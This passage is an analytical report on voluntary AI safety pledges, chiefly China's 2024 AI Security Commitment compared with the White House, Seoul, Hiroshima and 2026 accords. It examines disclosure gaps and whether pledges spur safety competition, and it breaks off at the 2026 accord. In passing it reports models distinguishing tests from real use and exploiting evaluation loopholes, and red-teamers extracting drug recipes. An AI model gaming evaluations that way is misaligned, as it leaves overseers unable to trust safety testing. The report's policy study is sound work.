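# Voluntary AI safety and transparency commitments, including China's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Security Commitment: do they make developers compete to be safer?

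## What voluntary AI safety commitments are and what it would mean for them to work

A voluntary AI safety commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. A company might promise, for example, to test its AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, or to publish the results of those tests. Usually several companies, called signatories, sign the same text. Most pledges concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far.

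Voluntary pledges matter a good deal in AI because there is still little law governing how developers manage risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than a hundred experts, describes most AI risk management as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to require some practices by law.

### Who writes the pledges, and why not a law instead

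Governments often write the pledges that companies sign. The Biden administration developed its own text in 2023 and consulted twenty other governments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Britain and South Korea announced the pledge that companies signed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. In China the text came from an industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose secretariat is in the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that the ministry's backing gives the Chinese promises particular weight, since industry initiatives in China tend to follow government priorities.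 Pledges therefore differ in how voluntary they are. No statute requires a Chinese developer to sign, but refusing a text that its own ministry favours is presumably harder than declining an invitation to a foreign summit.

One reason for a government to prefer a pledge to a law is speed. In 2023 the White House called its pledges "an important bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation. A pledge can also take the place of a law. When President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a new accord in September 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is stuck. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported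 that the accord allows for its steps to become law one day. China offers a precedent, as Singer traces Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to AIIA recommendations and an industry pledge from 2019 and 2020.

Companies in different countries can also make similar pledges when treaty talks between their governments stall. In January 2025, Singer found that the US and Chinese governments agreed on very little about frontier AI, while companies in both countries were signing rather similar promises.

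In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe both good and bad reasons for companies to make voluntary commitments. A company can try different ways of meeting a promise, pursue goals other than legal compliance, and follow one approach in many countries. But breaking a pledge brings no penalty, and often nobody is responsible for checking, so a company can sign, change nothing, and still appear to have acted.

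### Five terms

*Pre-release testing* means testing a model's abilities, faults and safeguards before the public can use it. In 2025, several companies tested new models this way and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues report.

*Red-teaming* is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model do harm or break its rules, so that the developer can find its weaknesses before others do. For example, a red-teamer might try to get a chatbot to provide a drug recipe. Singer notes that someone reportedly got instructions for making methamphetamine from an early model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

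A *system card*, or model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. It included harmful answers that testers had got from an earlier version of the model.

A *safety framework* is a company's written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Unlike a system card, which describes one model, a framework also covers models the company has yet to build. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 is an early example. Companies' planned responses range from restricting access to pausing development or release, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

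An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download. DeepSeek's models are the best-known examples. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer can't control what they do with it, and they can remove its safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a fault after release or withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer's last chance to hold the model back is during testing before release.

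### The main pledges in order

- July 2023, the White House commitments: seven companies, then eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.
- May 2024, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments: sixteen companies at first.
- December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺, also translated "Artificial Intelligence Security Commitment"), or Chinese Commitment for short: seventeen companies at first.
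- September 2026, the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities: six companies.
- November 2026, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: ten companies on the first day.

Published versions of the Paris declaration list different numbers of endorsers. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies and remains open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each and does not include the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

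The memberships only partly overlap. One company, the Beijing developer Zhipu, appears among the first signatories in both AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the Seoul text, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). Of the six companies in the September 2026 accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris six weeks later. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. No company has signed all five commitments. This matters for claims about competition because the rivals a pledge is supposed to influence often have not signed it.

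### Four things a pledge might achieve

People who say that a pledge works may mean that the company did what it promised, that it now publishes more about its models, that its rivals raised their own standards in response, or that AI models cause less harm than they otherwise would. Some of these often happen without the others, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

Developers can fail to do even what they have promised. Around the time of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access by late April 2024.

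A company can also keep a commitment without leaving public evidence that it did. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight White House commitments of 2023 was a commitment to report publicly. A company could guard its model weights well and say nothing about it, perhaps for good security reasons. Conversely, companies publish some information for reasons other than a pledge. All sixteen signatories published something about what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. A developer wants customers to know what its product is good at, and would tell them with or without a pledge.

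If one company publishes more about safety, including things it would rather have kept quiet, that doesn't show that its rivals will do the same. They may read its new system card, take what is useful to them and go on releasing models with two paragraphs on safety.

Even if every developer raised its standards, harm might not fall, because the tests may be poor. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Many safety frameworks also do not connect the abilities they test for with the damage those abilities might do in the world, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update. Developers could therefore compete to publish longer and more rigorous test reports without reducing harm.

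### Upward competition, and how to tell it from a coincidence

Upward competition, better known as a "race to the top", is rivalry in which one firm's higher safety or disclosure standard leads others to match or exceed it. Trump gave a rough version of the idea after the September 2026 signing, when he told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

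A pledge has made developers compete to be safer only if a signatory changes its conduct after signing, the change goes beyond what the signatory would have done anyway, and rivals follow its example.

Timing is the easiest to check, but a difference of a few days can make it misleading. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, the day before the White House accord. Had it acted two days later, many people would have called the halt the accord's first result.

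Showing that a firm did more than it would have done anyway is much harder, because nobody can observe what a signatory would have done had it not signed. OpenAI's system cards illustrate this counterfactual problem. The company published the GPT-4 card in March 2023. In July 2023 it signed the White House pledge, which included a promise to report publicly on its systems' capabilities and limitations. It has published system cards for major models since then, so it has largely kept that promise. But it was already publishing system cards before it signed, so the later cards alone don't show that the pledge had an effect. To show that, they would have to contain something that the March 2023 card lacked, that the pledge asked for, and that OpenAI had no other reason to add.

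The other pledges have the same difficulty. Rugaber and colleagues observe that the companies already take some of the steps in the 2026 accord in some form, or had promised them before. Anthropic had a safety framework eight months before it promised in Seoul to publish one. There is also a selection effect, because a pledge requires the least change from a company that already does what it requires. That company is likely to sign first, and will then look especially faithful. Wang and colleagues found that the first group to sign in 2023 scored higher than the companies that signed in September. They guess that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. They want signatories to report, six months after signing, what they did for each commitment and whether it differed from what they would have done "absent making such commitments". Such reports would help, although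 companies are not neutral judges of whether a pledge changed what they did.

Several firms improving at once does not show that higher standards are spreading from one competitor to another. If six companies sign the same text on the same day and then all appoint auditors, they have coordinated, which may be worthwhile, but none of them has had to respond to a rival's higher standard. A shared shock can also lead firms to improve together. According to Duball, a hack of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, over which OpenAI now faces a lawsuit, set off the latest push for safety measures. Firms that tighten their controls this winter may be reacting to the hack, the accord or the prospect of being sued. The best sign of upward competition would be a signatory publishing a kind of test result that nobody had published before, and a competitor publishing the same kind of result or a better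 one some months later, with no new law or scandal to explain it. Ideally, that competitor would never have signed the commitment.

### What evidence there is

Most of the evidence is indirect. Economic theory predicts when a public promise should change behaviour, and other industries have regulated themselves long enough for the results to be studied. The evidence on AI itself consists of scorecards from outside groups, counts of developers that publish test results, comparisons of the published reports, the dates on which firms acted, and a short legal record.

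Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on AI pledges, and it would be hard to do because there are so few frontier developers and no way to randomly assign half of them to sign. The closest substitute is a laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Participants played in pairs as competing developers and chose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but each Unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, after which every further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

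Contrary to the researchers' prediction, players facing a 60% maximum risk chose Unsafe about as often as players facing 90%. Players' own taste for risk did not predict their choices either, but their opponent's last move did. Across 338 participants, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so, and more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent chose Safe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

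That is mildly encouraging for upward competition, since it suggests that people in a race copy restraint as well as recklessness. But these findings came from exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the participants were individuals playing a short game, with no shareholders or reputation to protect. They also could not make promises to each other, so the game did not test whether promises would have been kept.

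## China's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Security Commitment: what the text promises

Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed the Chinese Commitment on 24 December 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, drafted the text and released it through the AIIA, according to CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025). CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the AIIA's secretary-general. CAICT describes the commitment as industry self-discipline, although the companies signed promises that a government institute had written.

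### The seventeen signatories

The English text, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), gives the signatories' registered names, and some of these are hard to recognise. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest", for example, and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". Under their familiar names, the signatories were:

- large technology companies: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, and ByteDance through its cloud subsidiary Volcano Engine
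- start-ups that build language models: 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu
- older AI companies: Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- the internet security company 360
- state telecoms operators: China Mobile, and China Telecom through its AI subsidiary.

Two well-known model developers, Moonshot and StepFun, are not on the list. A month after the signing, Singer named Moonshot alongside DeepSeek as a Chinese developer whose new reasoning model competed with OpenAI's o1. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed a statement by scientists in July 2025 that called for red lines on AI behaviour, but that statement did not bind the company.

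Like the other pledges, the Commitment leaves out some of its signatories' main rivals. This lets researchers compare signatories' conduct with that of two similar firms that did not sign.

### Safety, security or both

The Chinese title uses the word 安全 (*anquan*), which means both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually means that a system does not cause harm, and "security" that attackers cannot break into it or misuse it. Translators have chosen differently, so the document circulates as both the "Safety Commitments" and the "Security Commitment". The official English text mostly uses "safety and security".

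In Chinese regulation, AI "security" also covers political security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released in March 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. The questions cover 31 kinds of risk, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. A body that helped draft the standards also helped write a set of sample questions, which treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the Commitment's seventeen signatories contributed to the standards. China Media Project infers that the signatories probably also see the Commitment as a Party-led effort that puts political security first.

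That inference goes somewhat further than the text, which does not mention core socialist values or the regulator's standards. CAICT also seems to have had other dangers in mind. Concordia AI reported that when CAICT later asked signatories how they were carrying out the Commitment, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which both deal with severe risks such as help with biological weapons. But the Commitment is compatible with either reading. A company can say it has red-teamed a model without having to say whether it asked the model 2,000 questions about Taiwan and terrorism or spent weeks trying to get instructions for a nerve agent.

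### The six commitments

**Commitment I** requires a signatory to name someone responsible for AI safety, set up specialist teams to assess risks, and manage those risks from development to deployment. When it releases a model openly, it must take "appropriate" safety measures. It must also set "realistic" baselines for risk, but the text does not define "realistic". The Chinese wording is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs", and the company decides what its needs are.

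An outsider could check whether a company has announced a safety team, but not whether that team can delay a release. CAICT's own report suggests that many teams can't. Under the heading "small departments can hardly move big groups", it says that AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business department, which struggles to coordinate all the others. Outsiders can download an open-weight model and test its safeguards, but they have no agreed standard for judging whether the measures were appropriate.

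**Commitment II** requires signatories to have specialists red-team a model before releasing or updating it. For large models, the testing priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. An unreliable model could do a lot of everyday harm in these fields, such as by giving a patient the wrong dose. The list does not include biological weapons or cyberattacks.

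The English text says the experts will "rigorously" test models. The 2025 Chinese version has no matching word, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) says its first five commitments are unchanged from 2024. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company kept this promise. If researchers break a new model's safeguards within a day, the company may have skipped its tests, which would clearly break Commitment II, but it may also have run poor tests or found the weakness and released the model anyway, which would not clearly break it.

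**Commitment III** covers data security. A signatory must look for data poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious material in training data, and deal with it promptly. It must encrypt the data it handles in operation and restrict who can see it. It must also prevent its models from revealing business secrets, private information or files that users have uploaded. Outsiders mostly learn about this work when it fails, so a year without a known leak could mean good security or luck.

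**Commitment IV** extends this to infrastructure, the hardware and software that AI systems run on. Signatories promise regular penetration tests, in which authorized testers try to break in, and an emergency plan that assigns responsibilities. They also promise to "identify and report" vulnerabilities, but the text does not specify to whom. Companies have good reasons not to announce a weakness before fixing it, so a company could fully keep this commitment without producing any public evidence that it had.

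It is also unclear how far the duty extends when other people run the model. CAICT's report gives an example, though it does not connect it to the Commitment. Ollama, a program people use to run DeepSeek's models on their own machines, left a network port open by default and did not check who was connecting. Outside attackers could reach the model and extract information or feed it false material. DeepSeek did not make Ollama, and Commitment IV does not specify whether DeepSeek had to do anything about the flaw.

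**Commitment V** is about transparency. A signatory must disclose its safety governance measures, explain clearly what a model can do, where it is suitable and where it falls short, and tell the public about potential risks. This is the easiest commitment to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a document describing its model's limits. It is harder to tell whether the company left out the worst of them.

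**Commitment VI** covers research on newer kinds of AI, including agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. Signatories promise to assess risks in these areas, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", and to share their findings with the public. They also promise to develop AI that helps with pressing social problems. Outsiders can count published papers, but the text sets no minimum, and they couldn't tell whether a company had withheld an embarrassing study or never done one.

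### What a company can test and not publish

Commitments II and V matter most for competition over safety. Companies produce test results under Commitment II and publications under Commitment V, but neither commitment requires them to publish their test results.

Suppose a signatory's red team tries 1,000 times to get a new model to help with a cyberattack, and succeeds 300 times. The engineers retrain the model, the team repeats the test, and 120 attempts succeed. The company then releases the model. In the documentation, the company states that it has a safety team and red-teams every model before release. It describes the model as strong at programming and unsuitable for medical diagnosis, and warns that the model "may generate harmful content if misused".

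That company has kept both commitments, but the public does not learn that 12% of attempts still worked, that the team tested for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons, how long the testing took, or whether the company's previous model did better.

One could read Commitment V more strictly. The red team knows that people can misuse the model for cyberattacks, so this is a potential risk, and documentation that did not mention misuse at all would probably break the promise. But a single general sentence about misuse is enough to keep it. The Chinese text is firmer than the English about publication, since companies must "publicly disclose" (公开披露) the information and not merely provide it. It is weaker about what they must disclose, because 功能 is closer to "functions" than to "capabilities". A company could therefore tell customers that the model can write code without saying how good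 it is at cyberattacks.

This is a serious gap for upward competition because a rival that reads the documentation finds no number to match or beat. The company could publish its 12% anyway, but it would look worse than competitors that had published nothing.

### What the text leaves out

The Commitment contains no deadlines. Signatories must red-team before a release and carry out penetration tests regularly, but the text gives no date by which they must have a safety team, a baseline or a disclosure page. CAICT partly made up for this after the companies had signed by asking them to send details by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they use for safety evaluations, so that it could compile good practices for the industry. This request was not one of the Commitment's terms.

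The text also sets no thresholds, meaning levels of danger at which a company has to act, for example by withholding a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Under Commitment I, each company sets its own baseline, and no clause requires it to publish that baseline or withhold a model that falls below it. A company needs "processes and measures" for mitigating risks, but it can reduce a risk only slightly and still release the model. This is arguably the largest omission, because testing changes little if a company can release a model that fails.

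Companies may inform the public through "model documentation, service agreements, or others", so one signatory could comply by publishing forty pages of test methods and another by putting a sentence in its terms of service.

Signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text gives no auditor, regulator or researcher a right to see a model before release or to inspect a company's records. When CAICT announced a revised version in July 2025, it promised to work with signatories through disclosure and "test verification" (测试验证). Its January 2026 report still described such testing as something the industry could do in future to make sure that companies' disclosures were true.

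Finally, there is no penalty for breaking the promises, not even removal from the list of signatories. Concordia AI noted the lack of binding enforcement but took CAICT's active follow-up as a sign of serious intent. That seems fair, since CAICT asked for details three months later, and companies presumably notice that it is paying attention. But CAICT wrote the promises, and its follow-up doesn't penalize companies that break them.

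### The Seoul text and the ministry behind the Chinese one

Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offers the best-known interpretation of the Commitment. He believes the Seoul Commitments, which companies first signed seven months earlier, directly inspired it. Both texts include red-teaming, transparency about what models can and cannot do, and internal safety structures, and some of the wording is identical. He also sees the Commitment as part of a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an idea shortly before joining an international one. In 2023, for instance, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit.

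Given the similarities, the Chinese drafters probably borrowed from the Seoul text, but they wrote more about data and infrastructure security and added the line about open-source releases, an area where Chinese developers are especially strong. They also left out the Seoul text's central commitment, that companies should define dangerous levels of risk and plan what to do if a model reaches them. This omission may have been deliberate. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to boost the economy and worried about repeating its earlier crackdown on technology firms.

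Singer sees extra weight in the ministry's backing, but that weight depends on what the ministry wants. A later analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was AI innovation for economic growth, even though they had signalled concern about safety. A company that understands this priority might decide to sign the Commitment but not let it delay a release.

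The Cyberspace Administration, not the ministry, decides whether a chatbot can launch. China Media Project explains that developers must file their models with the agency and meet its standards. The agency can therefore block a release to enforce its own rules, which are largely about content, while the Commitment's broader promises depend on the ministry's goodwill.

### The revision of July 2025

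On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT led the release of a revised text, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) gives the Framework in Chinese and English and presents it as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, whereas the earlier text carried the AIIA's name.

CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions that include CAICT, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit and describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. An official of China's economic planning agency confirmed at the Shanghai conference that CnAISDA had government support. But it is poorly placed to enforce anyone's commitments. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren,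 Singer and Guest, 2025) reported in October 2025 that it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own and mainly represented China in international discussions.

The revision left the first five commitments unchanged and rewrote the sixth. Signatories would now strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and prevent its misuse in "high-risk scenarios". The new text defines neither phrase. Yu Xiaohui hinted at their meaning at the same conference when he warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, but the Framework mentions none of these.

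The new sixth commitment also drops the 2024 version's references to "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and to bias and discrimination. Concordia AI regards the revision as putting slightly more emphasis on frontier safety. That is right about misuse, but the new wording is weaker on the danger that an AI system behaves in ways its developer can't control. This is odd, because CnAISDA's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, though the Framework contains no thresholds.

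A seventh commitment, on international cooperation, is new. Companies would join global discussions of AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They would also teach the public about AI and train people to use it. Outsiders could easily check whether a company had sent someone to a conference, but they would learn little about its models from that.

Five more companies had joined by then, bringing the total to 22. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Qi An Xin and Sangfor, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them mainly develops frontier models, so their joining did little to make up for the absence of Moonshot and StepFun.

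#### Did DeepSeek stay out?

Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". If they were right, China's best-known developer had backed away after seven months. But a reader commented beneath the article that there had been no second signing, and that the Framework was only a plan for the AIIA's future work.

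CAICT's publications support the reader's main point. Its announcement of the Framework lists no companies, and its January 2026 report mentions the Framework but gives no signatories for it. Unless both documents omit a signing, no company signed the Framework, so DeepSeek did not decline to sign something that others had signed. The report counts 22 signatories of the December 2024 Commitment, which matches the original seventeen plus the five newcomers and suggests that DeepSeek never withdrew. The reader was less accurate in calling the Framework a work plan, because it consists of promises in the same form as the Commitment's.

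The 22 companies signed the six commitments of 2024. There is no public sign that any of them, including DeepSeek, has separately accepted the revised sixth commitment or the new seventh, which makes it harder to hold them to the newer wording.

### The same method for AI agents

Chinese companies and official bodies have kept using such pledges, and have recently extended them to AI agents. In July 2026, Tencent, Baidu, Meituan and 28 other companies were the first to sign a convention on how agents handle personal information, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026).

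A broader text followed on 4 November 2026, when CAICT and nineteen other organisations, including Alibaba, Ant Group, Huawei, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a self-discipline convention on the development of AI agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) relays CAICT's account that the China Federation of Internet Societies organised the drafting. By the same account, the convention carries out an instruction to "strengthen industry self-discipline" that the government had already issued in a policy document on agents.

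Safety is only part of the convention. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) summarises its eight measures in English. They include building shared infrastructure for agents, making different companies' agents work together, and spreading their use in industry. The security measure is more concrete than much of the 2024 Commitment. It includes risk assessment in advance, monitoring while agents run, and automatic cut-offs when an agent behaves abnormally, according to 崔 (2026) in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, a report for the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The founders also undertake to share information about risks and respond to them jointly. One of the dangers they want to prevent is agents' behaviour getting out of control, a concern that had been dropped from the sixth commitment a year earlier.

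The founders promised to accept supervision by industry organisations and the public, much as the 2024 signatories had. Neither 崔 nor 快科技 mentions a duty to publish the results of tests on agents, which the public would need for that supervision.

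## What other pledges ask firms to publish about testing before release

A company can keep the Chinese Commitment without publishing any test results. Of five other pledges, the two from 2023, a set of commitments to the White House and a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, come closest to requiring companies to publish what their tests found. Later pledges added danger thresholds and outside audits but are vaguer about publishing test results.

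### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang and colleagues record that companies signed in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The White House's July and September texts contain the same eight commitments, but the White House changed which models they cover. In the July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. In the September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, these promises apply to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best.

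This change matters a lot for companies that are not in the lead. Suppose a company's best model is well behind GPT-4, and it releases a new one that almost catches up. The July wording would not commit it to publishing a report, because the new model does not beat the frontier, but the September wording would.

The July wording also leaves unclear what date "current" refers to. If it means July 2023, the pledge covers nearly every major model since. If the frontier moves as new models are released, only the company in the lead ever has to report, and its rivals can release models that are almost as capable without publishing anything. Neither text makes clear which reading is correct, or whether the first seven companies moved to the September definition. Both definitions also exclude a small model that is unusually good at one dangerous task, because they cover only models that are more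 powerful "overall".

For the models that are covered, signatories promised internal and external red-teaming before all major public releases. They would pay particular attention to:

- biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- cyberattacks
- what a model can do when it has access to tools or physical systems
- whether it can copy itself
- bias and discrimination.

The September text adds that companies need to do this only where it is relevant to what the model can do and how people will use it. Still, the list focuses much more on severe risks than the Chinese Commitment's testing priorities do, which include education and finance but not weapons.

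The sixth commitment requires a company to publish a report for each significant new release, including its safety evaluations and "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Adversarial testing is another term for red-teaming, so the company is promising to publish the red-teaming results it used to decide whether to release the model.

The one exception is that companies need to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". This is reasonable in principle, since a full account of how testers got a model to design a pathogen could help someone else do it. But each company decides what is responsible. Read strictly, the exception covers safety evaluations but not the results of adversarial testing, which appear later in the same sentence. The drafters probably didn't intend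 this distinction, because adversarial test results on biological weapons can be just as sensitive.

The text also sets no deadline for the reports, so a company could keep the promise as written by publishing its report six months after releasing the model to customers.

Outsiders take some part in the testing through external red-teaming and prizes for people who find faults. But Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies were keeping the commitments. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but nobody revoked the companies' commitments.

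### The Seoul Commitments of 2024

The first sixteen signatories in Seoul included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI had signed the Chinese Commitment less than two months earlier, so three companies, counting Zhipu, have now signed both.

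The Seoul text, which AGORA reproduces, applies to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose current models are less capable than that can therefore sign without taking on any obligations for them.

A company must assess the risks of covered models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must also set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless adequately reduced. It should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. The company promises not to develop or release a model if it can't bring the risk below the threshold. Neither the 2023 White House text nor the Chinese Commitment includes this promise.

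The main thing signatories must publish is a safety framework that covers these matters, which they promised to do by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that published frameworks after the Seoul summit, but according to a civil-society tracker cited in the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), only six firms had fully met the commitments by the deadline. A company may change its approach, including its thresholds, if it explains the change publicly.

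A framework need not include test results for any particular model. Seoul signatories also promised to tell the public what their models can do, where they fall short, and which uses are and aren't suitable. This promise is worded almost identically to the heading of the White House's sixth commitment, and the other best practices in the same paragraph of the Seoul text closely follow the other seven headings. But the Seoul drafters left out the explanation under each heading, including the sentence that required companies to publish safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. A company can therefore keep the Seoul promise by describing in general terms what its model can and can't do.

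Signatories must also be open about how they carry out their promises, but the exceptions are wider than those of 2023. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, or "sensitive commercial information" if the harm from disclosing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. The second exception is a problem if companies are meant to compete on safety, because a bad test result is almost always commercially sensitive. A company that scores worse than its rival has a reason to say that publishing the result would hurt its business, and nobody else has the authority to decide whether the public benefit would outweigh that harm.

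Companies should still share what they withhold with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". Zhipu's home government is China's and Anthropic's is the United States'. Each government might learn something about its own companies, but wouldn't necessarily be able to compare them with the other country's.

### The Hiroshima code and its reporting form

The G7 governments issued their code in October 2023, between the second White House round and the Seoul summit. The official text, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, lists eleven actions for developers of "the most advanced AI systems" but does not say how to tell which systems qualify. It is weaker than the other pledges because governments wrote it as voluntary guidance, most of its sentences contain "should",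 and companies that have not endorsed it have not promised anything.

Its recommendations are fairly demanding, though. Developers should combine internal tests with independent external ones and run them at several points, particularly before release. The list of risks resembles the White House's but adds others, such as threats to democratic values and the danger that one event could set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city.

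Developers should publish a report with "meaningful information" for every significant new release. The report could include, for example, details of the evaluations and the results of the red-teaming used to decide whether the system was ready to leave development. Reports should be clear enough for users to understand, and developers should keep them up to date. This clause has no exception for dangerous findings or commercial secrets. But since the contents are only examples, a company could leave out its red-team results and argue that the rest of the report was meaningful.

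The governments also said they would develop tools for monitoring how companies apply the code. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the resulting form, which it launched in February 2025. According to Brookings, the form has 39 questions in seven sections and is meant to make companies' measures against risk easier to compare.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* is unlikely to make developers compete on test results. Its form includes a question about how a company tests whether a system is fit to move "beyond the development stage". The code recommends publishing the results of those tests, but the question covers only the method. A company could answer it fully by describing its red team, without revealing how often the team succeeded.

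The OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete. Companies are told to leave out confidential and proprietary data, and are responsible for the accuracy of their answers. The public cannot learn much about the tests on a frontier model from a form completed that quickly, but the answers may show whether a company has a testing programme at all.

The OECD accepts submissions to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* at any time and publishes them, so a company's answers need not coincide with the release of a model. The second version of the reporting form is also open to organisations that deploy or provide advanced AI without developing it. OECD analysts drew on submissions from twenty organisations for their preliminary findings. The OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with other frameworks.

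### The White House Joint Commitment of September 2026

The second White House pledge covers companies' internal controls more than their public reports. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump published it on 29 September 2026 as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the first pledge in July 2023, did not.

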